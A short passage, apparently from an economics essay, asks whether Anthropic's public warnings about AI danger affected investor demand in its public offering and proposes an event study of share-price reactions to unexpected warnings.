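Investors bought more shares in Anthropic than in any previous public offering, so a company can say its technology might end humanity and still attract investment. But that doesn't confirm the fourth prediction, because investors might have paid even more if the company had said less about the danger.

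Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can test the prediction with an event study. They would compare the share price just before and just after an unexpected warning, and subtract the movement of similar companies over the same period. Before the offering, Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that Anthropic's value had fallen by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. An event study works only for surprises, so it could measure the effect of the next resignation but not of warnings that investors have heard since Anthropic was founded.
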